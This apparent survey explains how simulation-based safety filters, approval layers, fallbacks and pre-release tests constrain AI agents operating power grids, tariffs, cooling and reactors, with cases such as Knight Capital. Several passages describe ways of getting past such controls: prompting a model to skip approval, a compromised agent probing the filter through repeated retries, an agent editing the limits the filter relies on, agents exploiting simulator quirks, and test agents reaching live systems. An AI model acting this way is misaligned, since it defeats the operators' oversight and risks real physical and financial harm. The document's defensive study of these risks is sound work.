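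The agent must also be unable to change anything the filter relies on. Rafy's list of parts that must be trustworthy includes the estimate of the grid's state, the network model and the limits. An agent with permission to edit line ratings could get the filter to release any action that overloads a line, without operating a switch itself. At the tariff company, the agent should have no write access to the billing system or to the elasticity in the twin.

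*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests a similar separation on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. An operator types a request, and the language model replies with either an answer or the name of a tool and its inputs. Separate software, called the governance layer, reads the reply as data and never runs it as code. The layer accepts only nine listed tools, checks the inputs and stops a request after five steps. Three of the tools need the operator's approval to run. The layer also fills in every number in an answer from the tools' results.

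Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Some tasks were designed to trick the model into using an unlisted tool or skipping approval. The layer enforced its rules in every run. In a separate set of 354 runs, the team tested their main model without the layer, and all 45 runs that required approval went ahead unapproved. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds to requests that took the model about two seconds.

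In 36 of the 45 unapproved runs, the operator had asked for exactly that tool, and with the layer removed, nothing was left to request approval. This makes the runs less alarming, but the comparison confirms that the layer, not the model, provided the protection.

The study also provides little evidence about dangerous actions, because none of the three restricted tools switches real equipment. One simulates the loss of a line and the other two start forecasts. A script played the operator and approved the proposals. In three runs of a further campaign, the model proposed an outage of one line when the request had named two, and the layer held the proposal for approval as usual. The human trial that the team plans next could test whether a busy operator would notice the missing line.

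The layer does not predict consequences. If it controlled a real switch, it would confirm that somebody had approved the command, but its rules would not block a command that would overload a line. TwinGridShield checks the physics but not whether anyone authorized the action. An operator could run both checks in sequence.

### When the state changes after the check

A correct verdict can go out of date before the action takes effect. Suppose the filter approves the £10.50 tariff with £0.7 million to spare, and the company has to give customers 30 days' notice. A cold spell during that month adds £1 million to revenue, so the tariff now leads to a breach.

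Security researchers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. For language-model agents, *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it as a change to the environment after an agent reads a state and before it acts on that state. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on the subject.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on web pages that change while the agent is deciding what to do, and found that acting on outdated information was a widespread problem. For example, an agent may decide to buy something because the price is below the user's limit. The page then refreshes with a higher price, but the "confirm" button stays in the same place and the agent clicks it.

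The proposed remedy is to record changes to the page while the agent plans, check the records just before the click, and cancel the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Some delay remains because a web page, like a power grid, cannot be frozen while an agent decides.

The European blackout of 4 November 2006, which cut power to more than 15 million customers, involved no AI but shows how much an outdated check can matter. The German network operator E.ON Netz had planned to switch off a high-voltage line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass beneath it. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) of UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, the operators concerned had properly prepared the switching for the early hours of 5 November. E.ON then changed the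 time and told its neighbours very late, and nobody prepared the new plan or checked that the system would stay secure. E.ON's staff judged from experience that the switching would be safe, but later analysis showed that the grid could not have withstood the loss of one more line.

The lines held at first. About half an hour after the switching, rising load set off an alarm, and E.ON's staff changed a connection at a substation to reduce the current, again without a simulation, but the current rose. A power-flow calculation might have caught this second mistake. But a filter that checked only the state immediately after the first action might well have released that action, because the danger was in what would happen if anything else went wrong.

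The best protection against outdated checks is to run the simulation again just before the action takes effect. Where a person has to approve the action, the system can also limit how long the proposal may wait. In the system of Mylonas and colleagues, the tool runs when the operator approves it, and the approval request expires after a set time, 300 seconds by default. Each request works once and applies only to the tool and inputs that the operator saw, so an agent cannot get approval for one command and use it for another. However, the request is not tied to the state of the grid, so if a line failed while a proposal was waiting, the operator could still approve the proposal until the request expired.

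Slow simulators make the problem worse because the state they started from is older by the time they finish. Zhang and colleagues, who built the DCVerse system for data centre cooling, note that detailed airflow simulations often take too long for real-time control. Such simulations may still have less model error than quick ones.

### Doing nothing

After a veto, the simplest fallback is to leave the system as it is. TwinGridShield does this while it waits for a person or another controller. The safety check in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) goes further and ends the agent's run at the first blocked action. It also fails closed, meaning that a crash or timeout in the check blocks the action.

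Vetoing an action without substituting another is sensible for an agent that sends emails, because an unsent email usually does no harm. It can be dangerous in a plant, where the process continues after the veto. The tank from the previous section overflows at 5 metres, fills by 5 centimetres a minute and has a valve that takes 10 minutes to close. At 4.5 metres, an agent proposes closing the valve halfway. The filter correctly predicts an overflow and vetoes the action. The valve stays fully open, and the tank overflows sooner than it would have under the agent's plan.

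Simulated tests can hide this danger. In driving experiments by Pandya and colleagues, one guard stopped the run whenever it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate of all the guards, but only because the simulation ended before the car could hit anything, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guard.

The filter should treat doing nothing as another proposed action and simulate it too. If every option, including doing nothing, leads to a breach, the filter needs a way to rank the breaches, because labeling each option only "safe" or "unsafe" gives it no basis for choosing between a brief overload and a long one.

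### Changing the action

The filter can change an unsafe action instead of blocking it. Projection replaces the action with the nearest permitted one, as the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger does. In DCVerse, which also uses projection, several trained agents propose cooling settings, the twin tests each proposal, and the system moves any unsafe one to the nearest safe settings before choosing the best.

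Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection needs a measure of distance, which may not exist when the actions are separate choices. For example, if opening line 7 is unsafe, no other line is meaningfully "nearest" to it.

Even with numerical settings, the nearest action depends on the units. Suppose a data centre's servers would run 1.5 degrees too hot, and the system can fix this by cooling the supply air by 1.5 degrees, by raising the fan speed by 15 percentage points, or by a mixture of the two. If the software measures fan speed in percentage points, 15 is a much bigger change than 1.5, so projection cools the air by almost the full 1.5 degrees. If it measures fan speed as a fraction, the same change is only 0.15, so projection raises the fan speed by almost the full 15 points. The two settings may differ a good deal in energy use, so somebody has to choose the scale deliberately.

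Projection also tends to put the system at the edge of what is allowed. The tariff filter changes a proposed £11 to about £10.80, which the twin predicts will bring in almost exactly £102 million. Given the uncertainty about elasticity assumed earlier, that price has a nearly 50% chance of breaching the cap. The permitted set therefore has to be narrowed by the margin before the filter projects anything onto it.

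The filter can also replace an unsafe action with a safe one unrelated to the original, either chosen at random from the permitted actions or supplied by a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. All of them kept the system safe, and replacement, the simplest, performed best on average. However, the agents trained with the filter in place and could adapt to it, so the ranking may not hold when the filter is added to an agent that has already been trained.

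Changing an action can also disrupt the agent's plan. Zhang and colleagues warn that projection may reduce performance because the system no longer follows the agent's learned decision rule. For a language-model agent, the filter should at least report the substituted action to the agent, which may otherwise plan its next steps as if its own action had gone ahead.

### Letting the agent try again

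Because a language model can use an explanation, a filter can send back its reasons for blocking an action and ask for a new proposal. This slightly raised task success in the LeanGuard tests described earlier. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) has a similar step, in which a language model receives the original request, the risky actions and an analysis of the risk, and plans again. In its worked example, a plan to heat an electronic device in a microwave becomes a plan to put the device on a table, which is safe only because it drops the task.

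Each retry is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. Suppose that it wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, independently each time. The chance that at least one of four unsafe proposals gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%.$$

To keep the total at 5% over four attempts, the filter would have to accept no more than about 1.3% of unsafe proposals each time.

An agent's repeated attempts are not independent. Repeating the same proposal in the same state doesn't help, because a deterministic simulator returns the same result. But an agent that learns why a proposal failed can do better than chance. If the filter blocks a price of £11 and reports that it would bring in £102.3 million, the agent can lower the price a few pence at a time until the prediction just passes. Even without bad intent, it can end up so close to the limit that a small error in the simulator could hide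 a breach.

Retries add little risk with a reliable agent but much more with a compromised one. In Rafy's experiment, 6% of proposals were meant to be unsafe in normal conditions and 84% under attack. Suppose again that the filter independently accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and never blocks safe ones. With a single attempt, an unsafe action gets through in 0.3% of normal cases and 4.2% of attacks. Allowing up to four attempts raises those figures to about 0.32% and 12.4%, roughly tripling the risk under attack. A run of vetoes is itself a sign that something is wrong, so after two or three the filter should stop taking new proposals and alert someone.

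*SafeCoEvo* (2026) tries to limit probing through the agent's instructions, which tell it not to use the checker to test plans it already knows are unauthorized or infeasible, and not to treat a "safe" verdict as proof of permission. These are good instructions, but a manipulated agent may ignore them, so a limit in the filter is more dependable. When Mylonas and colleagues switched off their five-step limit, one run made 14 calls.

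Retries can cause harm even when the filter makes no mistakes. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps submitting expired one-time codes can get its user locked out repeatedly.

### Handing over to a controller or a person

When time is short, the filter can hand control to a simpler system, as in the Simplex architecture, but the difficulty is doing so early enough. Krasowski and colleagues consider a failsafe controller the only feasible replacement in complex situations where there is no time to work out the full set of safe actions.

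Pandya and colleagues tested this with a recovery controller that reached the goal in 82% of simulated drives when it was in control throughout. They paired it with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. This combination did not substantially improve on the unguarded agent's success rate, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late to prevent a crash. Their own guard did better because they trained the monitor and recovery controller together, so it intervened while recovery was still possible. A simulator's horizon must likewise cover at least the time the fallback needs to work.

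A human reviewer can consider factors that the limits leave out. In Zhang and colleagues' design, an expert sees the twin's predictions and may approve the action, modify it or choose a conservative strategy. There is time for this review in data centre cooling, where the system changes its settings every few minutes, but not in a car about to hit an obstacle. Reviewers also need to see the prediction, as the decisions in 2006 showed. Rafy warns that operators who see many suggestions may start to accept them automatically.

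The system must do something while a person decides, so asking a person works only in combination with another fallback. Suppose the filter vetoes an action when the tank is at 3.5 metres with the valve open. In 20 minutes the level will reach 4.5 metres, the last point at which closing the valve prevents an overflow. In the meantime, the agent can make one or two more proposals and the operator on duty can look at the predictions. If neither has settled on a safe action a few minutes before the deadline, a simple controller closes the valve.

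## Testing an agent's whole decision rule before release

Before an agent goes live, a company can connect it to the simulator alone and watch it operate for simulated months or years. For each run, the testers draw a starting state and a series of outside events, such as weather, demand and equipment faults. The agent chooses an action, the simulator works out the next state, and these steps repeat until the run ends. The testers record the worst value reached for each limit. The company releases the agent only if it stayed within the limits in every run, or in a large enough share of them.

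It makes sense to run the test both with and without the filter that will later check individual actions. Without the filter, the test shows how often the agent proposes something unacceptable. With it, the test also shows how often vetoes interrupt useful work and how well the fallback works. However, if the filter and the test use the same simulator, the breach rate with the filter on will be low for almost any agent, because the filter has already removed the actions that the simulator flags as unsafe.

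### Choosing a controller in DCVerse

DCVerse, the data centre cooling system mentioned earlier, uses this kind of test to choose among several candidate agents. Zhang and colleagues built its twin from the layout of a real data centre and the manufacturers' equipment specifications, then adjusted it to match historical measurements. The agents control the fan speed and the temperatures of the chilled water and the air supplied to the servers. The limits come from the operator's service agreement, which requires air entering the servers to stay between 18°C and 27°C, with a relative humidity of 30% to 60%. The agents also try to minimize power use, which has no set limit.

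The team generated candidates by training agents in the twin with several reinforcement learning algorithms and many different settings. Some agents controlled only the air supply, while others also controlled the water temperature. During training, a breach of the temperature or humidity limits cost the agent reward, so the limits were soft. They became hard at the screening stage, where the team discarded any candidate that breached them, used too much energy or had not learned a stable decision rule. From the set $\Pi$ of remaining candidates, the method picks the one with the best average score in the twin:

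$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, \hat M)}\,[R(\tau)].$$

Here $\pi$ is a decision rule, $\hat M$ is the twin, $\tau$ is the course of events when the rule runs in the twin, and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward.

The best agent that controlled only the air supply used 3.08% less energy than a conventional rule-based controller. The best one that also controlled the water used 4.09% less. Both stayed within the temperature and humidity limits throughout the evaluation. The twin also helped explain the savings. Both agents ran the fans more slowly than the conventional controller. The agent that also controlled the water chose colder water, which made the chillers work harder but let the pumps move less water, for a net saving. An engineer can check an explanation like this against experience before trusting the agent with real equipment.

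These figures all come from agents running in the twin, not from a live site. The real data centre supplied only the layout and measurements, although the abstract refers to case studies "on a real-world data center cooling system". This is common in the field. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the twin to the physical system.

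The twin's reported accuracy supports the energy savings better than it supports the claim of full compliance. The paper gives accuracy figures for six quantities, including the total power of the cooling plant, with an average error of 1.86%, and the temperature of the air returning from the servers, with an average error of 0.97%. It gives none for the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers, which the limits apply to. Even for energy, the two agents differ by only about one percentage point, which is less than the average error in total power, although some of that error may cancel out because both agents ran in the same twin.

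Another weakness is that the same twin was used to train, screen and score the candidates. An agent can score well because it controls cooling well or because it has learned to exploit some quirk of the twin, and picking the top scorer from a large pool favors both kinds of agent. Zhang and colleagues argue that a diverse pool helps because its best member is at least as good as any other, but the method may not pick that member, because it chooses by simulated score. They list testing on scenarios kept out of training as one way to choose, but the case study does not describe any such tests.

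### What a clean record proves

Suppose the tariff agent gets through 1,000 simulated years without exceeding the revenue cap. This does not show that its breach rate is zero, because an agent that breaches the cap once in 5,000 years would probably pass as well. If each run has a probability $p$ of a breach and the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

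$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%, and an agent with a higher breach rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on what counts as a run. For the tariff agent, a run is a year, so the bound allows about one breach in 330 years. If a cooling agent's run is a day, the same bound allows about one breach a year. Supporting a claim of at most one breach in a million runs takes three million clean runs, which may be feasible with a quick simulator but not with one that takes an hour per run.

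The runs also have to be independent. The 8,760 hours in a simulated year do not count as 8,760 runs, because neighbouring hours share the same weather and equipment state. The full compliance that Zhang and colleagues report is therefore based on far fewer independent runs than the number of readings taken during the evaluation.

The bound also fails when testers try many agents and report only the one that passed. An agent with a true breach rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a breach. If a company tests 50 such agents, each on its own 1,000 runs, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. The bound fails in a similar way when developers keep adjusting one agent until it passes the same set of runs. Testers can avoid both problems by holding back a fresh set of situations and using it once, on the final candidate.

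Finally, the bound covers only the situations that the simulator generates, in the proportions it generates them. Suppose that one real year in 100 brings a fuel crisis that the simulator never generates, and that the agent breaches the cap in half of those years. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, more than the 0.3% that the test allowed for, and additional runs would not reveal it. The bound also holds only if the simulator's predictions are correct.

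### Looking for rare failures

Other dangerous situations can occur in the simulator but are too rare to show up reliably in ordinary runs. Suppose the tariff agent handles a very cold winter, which comes once in 20 years, by lowering its price as revenue approaches the cap. It can also handle a failure of the company's meter data, which happens once in 500 years. If both happen in the same winter, the agent lacks data on how much electricity customers are using, keeps the price too high and breaches the cap. If the two events are independent, they coincide about once in 10,000 years, so 1,000 ordinary runs have only about a 10% chance of including this case.

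The simplest remedy is for testers to set up such combinations by hand, but this covers only the ones they think of. A search program can look for others. It runs the agent, measures how far revenue stayed below the cap, makes small changes to the weather and the timing of faults, and keeps the changes that bring revenue closer to the cap. After enough repetitions, it may find a breach, which engineers can replay and fix. Such a search doesn't show how likely the breach is, because the program steered the simulation towards it. A search that finds no breach doesn't prove the agent is safe either, since it may have missed the combinations that cause one.

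To estimate the probability, testers can use importance sampling, which draws the rare conditions more often than they really occur and then corrects for having done so. If $p(z)$ is the real probability of a situation $z$ and $q(z)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated breach rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{breach in } z_i]\;\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}.$$

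In the tariff example, the testers could give half of the simulated years a very cold winter and, independently, half of them a meter failure. About 250 of 1,000 runs would then have both, and the agent would breach the cap in each. The combination has a probability of 1 in 4 in the test but 1 in 10,000 in reality, so the testers count each breach as 1/2,500 of a breach. The 250 breaches then add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

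The correction is accurate only if the probabilities that go into it are. If cold weather makes meters fail ten times as often and the testers don't account for this, they will estimate a tenth of the true rate of 1 in 1,000, however many runs they do. They also have to decide which conditions the search may vary, so neither method would find the fuel crisis unless someone had put fuel prices into the simulator.

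### The rules for trading algorithms

Financial regulators have long dealt with programs that act faster than anyone can review. The EU's main rules on testing such programs are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms, and its testing rules cover algorithms that lead to the execution of orders.

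The text that the European Commission adopted in July 2016 requires a firm to have a clear method for testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. A person chosen by senior management must authorize the release. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. It may use one that belongs to an exchange or a vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. It must also check that the algorithm passes orders and data correctly to and from the exchange's system.

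These provisions state what the tests must establish, but they don't prescribe a type of simulator, a number of runs or an acceptable failure rate. The rules on stress tests are more specific. At least once a year, a firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. This is a hand-built rare case, and the test is easy to carry out and audit. But the test becomes much milder after six quiet months, when a sudden rush would differ most from what the firm has recently handled.

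Besides testing, RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits before deployment on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the size and number of its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. The preamble says that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should monitor a newly introduced algorithm more closely. Once the algorithm is live, automatic controls must block orders with prices outside a set range and orders of unusual value or volume. Another control counts how many times the system has repeated a strategy and, at a preset number, switches the system off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

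In the United States, the corresponding limits are in Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The rule contains little about how to test an algorithm, but it sets strict requirements for checking orders before they reach the market. A broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or duplication, and orders for securities that the customer may not trade. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, except for some regulatory checks that it may assign to another broker by contract. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

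The pre-trade limits in both sets of rules are simple comparisons and involve no simulation. A program can check an order's price against the current market price, or add the order's value to the firm's outstanding total, without predicting how other traders will respond. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits for the effect of orders on the market at different prices and levels of activity, which calls for some kind of estimate. But the firm makes that estimate when it sets the limit, so the check itself takes almost no time.

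Even simple limits need sensible thresholds. *Market Access Rule*, a compliance page from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms' recurring failings under Rule 15c3-5. Some firms set thresholds that are unreasonable for their business. Others lack adequate procedures for changing a threshold during the day, including for making sure that a temporary change is later reversed.

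The rules also predate the current generation of AI agents. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that RTS 6 does not explicitly mention AI. In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing for national supervisors that covers testing, pre-trade controls and, briefly, AI (ESMA, 2026). According to Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to consider how AI influences their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, but the briefing is not binding.

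### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it lost control of its order-routing software. The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes an old function, Power Peg, that sent these smaller orders while counting the shares already traded, and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

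In July 2012, Knight installed new code on its router for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. The router ran on eight servers. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them, and nobody checked the installation. Knight had rolled the code out in stages over several days, but the trading program had not yet begun, so the staged rollout gave Knight little chance to notice the mistake.

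When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into over 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

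More simulated trading with the new code would probably not have prevented this, because the new code worked wherever Knight had installed it. The eighth server was running a different program. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have shown that its counter no longer worked. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found that the new code was missing from the eighth server and averted the losses. For an agent built on a language model, the equivalent check is to confirm that every live machine is running the model version, instructions and tools that passed the test.

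The double-check would have caught this mistake, but a check on the router's output would have limited the damage from many others. The SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have shown the fault almost immediately, without a forecast or any knowledge of its cause.

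Knight had some limits, but they were not placed where they could stop these orders. A price control did not apply to orders received before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. The firm's monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades and did not display the limits, and staff had to notice problems themselves. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight settled the case for $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

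### Keeping the test separate from the real system

RTS 6 defines the live environment to include market data, databases and risk controls as well as the software that sends orders, and the tests have to take place outside all of it. An earlier incident at Knight shows why this separation matters. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and its automated price quotes cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only that desk's system without considering whether other systems could make similar errors.

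The opposite mistake is to let an agent under test act on the real world. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let agents reach real systems. A tariff agent could do the same if its test settings contained the address of the live billing system, and the extreme proposals that testers had deliberately provoked would then go out to customers. The company can guard against this by giving the test copy no live credentials and no network route to the billing system, so that a wrong address alone can't connect them.

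## When the simulator is wrong about the world

The filter released the £10.50 tariff because the twin, using an elasticity of -0.7, predicted revenue of £101.3 million. If the true elasticity is -0.5, the 5% price rise cuts sales by only 2.5%, to 9.75 million units, and the company earns £102.4 million, which is over the £102 million cap. The filter worked as designed, but the twin's sales forecast was about 1% too low. That error lowered the revenue prediction by about £1 million, which is more than the £0.7 million gap between the prediction and the cap.

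A simulator error does more harm when the action comes close to a limit. If the agent had proposed £10.20, the same mistake about customers would not have mattered, because revenue would have stayed under the cap either way.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

TwinGridShield, the power-grid filter, released no unsafe commands when its network model matched the simulated grid exactly. Rafy then changed the grid but not the filter's model. In one series of trials, the true load at each connection point was randomly higher or lower than the filter's figure. In the other, every line had a lower rating than the model assumed. The table gives the share of truly unsafe commands that the filter released.

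| Size of the mismatch | Loads wrong by up to this much, up or down | All line ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the line ratings do more damage than errors in the loads because they all go in the same direction. Suppose one line supplies ten towns that use 10 megawatts each, and the model rates the line at 120 megawatts. If each town's load is independently wrong by up to 20%, some towns use more than expected and others less, so the total usually lands within a few megawatts of the predicted 100. Even if all ten towns were at the top of the range, the line would only just reach its rating. But if the true rating is 20% lower, at 96 megawatts, the predicted load is enough to overload the line.

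In the tariff example, the twin applies one elasticity to all customers, so an error in it shifts everyone's predicted demand in the same direction and doesn't average out, even across a million customers.

Rafy observed no false blocks at any level of mismatch. The ratings trials could not have produced any, because every line was weaker than the model assumed, so any action the filter blocked was unsafe. Trials with lines stronger than the model assumed might have produced some. The percentages depend on ratings Rafy assigned for the experiment, so they don't predict the error rate on a real grid.

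### A small average error and a broken limit

Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) found model error in a more elaborate twin, built for a nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt and described in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*. A reinforcement learning agent plans the reactor's power output and pump maintenance. A filter called a reference governor then checks the planned power and adjusts it if the predicted result breaches a limit. One limit is a maximum temperature of 890 kelvin at the outlet of a heat exchanger.

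No plant of this design exists, so a detailed physics simulation called SAM stands in for it. SAM is too slow to run alongside a working plant, so the governor uses a fast approximate model built from SAM's output. In one demonstration, the requested power would have pushed the temperature over the limit, so the governor reduced the request until the fast model predicted that the temperature would stay within the limit. When the team ran the reduced request in SAM, the temperature still exceeded the limit.

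The fast model slightly underpredicts the temperature while the reactor is changing power. Over a simulated day, its error in core power stayed below 1% but was largest during these changes. Lim and colleagues judged the model by its average performance over long periods, and they concede that this makes it unreliable for particular moments close to a limit. A long-run average mostly reflects steady operation, when the temperature is easy to predict.

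### Where the errors come from

The simplest error is a wrong number, such as the elasticity or a line rating, in an otherwise sound model. New measurements can correct it if they reveal the true value.

A model can also leave out a process that matters. Suppose the tariff twin leaves out the weather, and analysts estimate price elasticity from a year in which a price rise coincided with a cold winter. Customers bought more because of the cold, so the analysts conclude that price barely affects demand. The twin then fits that year well but mispredicts demand in the next mild one. Chen and colleagues point out that wrong parameters, missing physics and a poorly trained approximation can all explain the same gap between prediction and observation, so an engineer can't tell from the gap alone what to fix. Poor approximation is a particular worry with learned models, which have little data on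 conditions that were rare in training.

Even a perfect model gives the wrong answer if its inputs are out of date or false. Addington (2026), in *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, gives the example of someone slightly altering a temperature sensor's readings, so that a digital twin moves millions of dollars' worth of medicines into cold storage they don't need. The commands would be valid and authorized, so ordinary security software would not flag them.

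Addington proposes logging a digest of each reading, much as TwinGridShield does for its decisions. This protects data after it leaves the sensor, but it doesn't help if someone warms the sensor with a hair dryer. The digest also uses no secret key, so an attacker who gets in before the true digest is logged can compute a valid one for a false reading. Addington acknowledges that the scheme needs some trusted sensors. A second instrument that measures something related, such as the cooling system's electricity use, would make a false reading easier to spot.

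Finally, the real system can change after the model is finished. Lim and colleagues simulated a fault that raised the temperature of the coolant returning from the steam generator. Their original twin could not detect the fault because it measured only core power, which the plant's controls kept on target throughout. The team added a measurement of coolant flow and retrained the fast model on data that included such faults. In a 24-hour test, the temperature still broke its limit when the fault began. It did so again later, because the fast model underpredicted temperatures under the new conditions and the governor was using a set of permitted states computed before the fault. The team had prepared for this specific fault, an advantage that operators of a real plant may not have.

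### Margins and what they cost

The simplest protection is a fixed margin. If the company requires predicted revenue to be at least £1 million below the cap, the filter vetoes £10.50 and allows modest increases only up to about £10.36. At the true elasticity of -0.5, that price brings in £101.8 million, which complies.

But a fixed margin doesn't account for the uncertainty of each prediction. The twin predicts revenue of £100.8 million for the £14 tariff discussed earlier, so that tariff passes even with the £1 million margin. If the true elasticity is -0.5, the tariff brings in £112 million. The same error in elasticity makes the revenue prediction wrong by about ten times as much at £14 as at £10.50, because the error in predicted sales grows with the size of the price rise.

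A worst-case bound deals with this. Suppose the analysts are sure that the elasticity lies between -0.4 and -1. The filter then checks each price rise using -0.4, the value that gives the highest revenue. It blocks a price of £14, since revenue could reach £117.6 million, and allows prices up to about £10.34. If the analysts could not rule out that customers ignore the price altogether, the maximum would fall to £10.20. The crude rule of multiplying the price by last year's volume gives the same maximum, so the twin would no longer add anything.

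A probability limit also takes account of how likely each value is. The earlier calculation gave the elasticity a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes a true value of -0.5 or weaker a one-in-44 event. Suppose the analysts decide that this is overconfident and use 0.2. Predicted revenue at £10.50 then has a standard deviation of £1.05 million around £101.3 million. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of a breach is

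$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{102 - 101.325}{1.05}\right) \approx 26\%.$$

If the company accepts a risk of at most 5%, the filter vetoes the tariff. The largest modest increase it allows is to about £10.32. It also vetoes £14, which has a 46% chance of breaching the cap.

The method is reliable only if the standard deviation is accurate. If the analysts had kept 0.1 when the correct figure was 0.2, a tariff of £10.45 would have passed the 5% limit even though its real chance of a breach was about 20%.

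Estimating the spread can also take a lot of computing, because the filter may have to run the simulator many times with different parameters. Chen and colleagues describe a shortcut from metal 3D printing, in which a trained model predicts the upper and lower ends of the likely range directly. The filter can then compare the upper end with the limit in a single step. They add that ranges from learned models don't automatically contain the true value as often as they should, and that some reflect only the model's uncertainty and leave out natural variation in the system.

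All these methods cost money when the twin is right. If the elasticity is -0.7, prices up to about £10.80 comply with the cap. A filter that stops at £10.32 would then block lawful tariffs and cost the company about £1.1 million a year in revenue.

Few studies measure how many false blocks such margins cause. Rafy recommends margins but does not test any. Addington reports that false blocks rose from 1.8% of proposed actions to 4.2% and then 9.7% as thresholds tightened in a toy supply-chain simulation. The published rule doesn't explain why the last figure is more than twice the second. It can only give an action a risk score of 0, 50, 100 or 150, and the thresholds used for those two figures treat these scores identically.

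### Setting the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction bases the margin on the simulator's record, without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. The company collects $m$ past tariffs that the twin's builders did not use to fit it. For each one, it subtracts predicted revenue from actual revenue, and then it sorts the differences from smallest to largest. For a risk of $\alpha$, the margin is the difference at position

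$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 past tariffs and a risk of 5%, $k$ is 19, so the margin equals the largest underprediction on record. With fewer than 19 tariffs the method can't offer a 5% guarantee at all, and a 1% guarantee takes 99. If the company sets one tariff a year, it needs 19 years of records, and its customers may have changed a good deal in that time.

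The method guarantees that actual revenue will exceed the prediction plus the margin at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. When this holds, the method can work well. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) tests a monitor that warns of an approaching safety limit, and the monitor's measured rate of missed warnings stayed below the guaranteed maximum.

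Exchangeability usually fails when a system runs continuously, because each state depends on the one before. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore adjusts the filter's threshold during operation. In its tests, the adjusted threshold allowed fewer unsafe actions than fixed thresholds did, without excessive use of the fallback.

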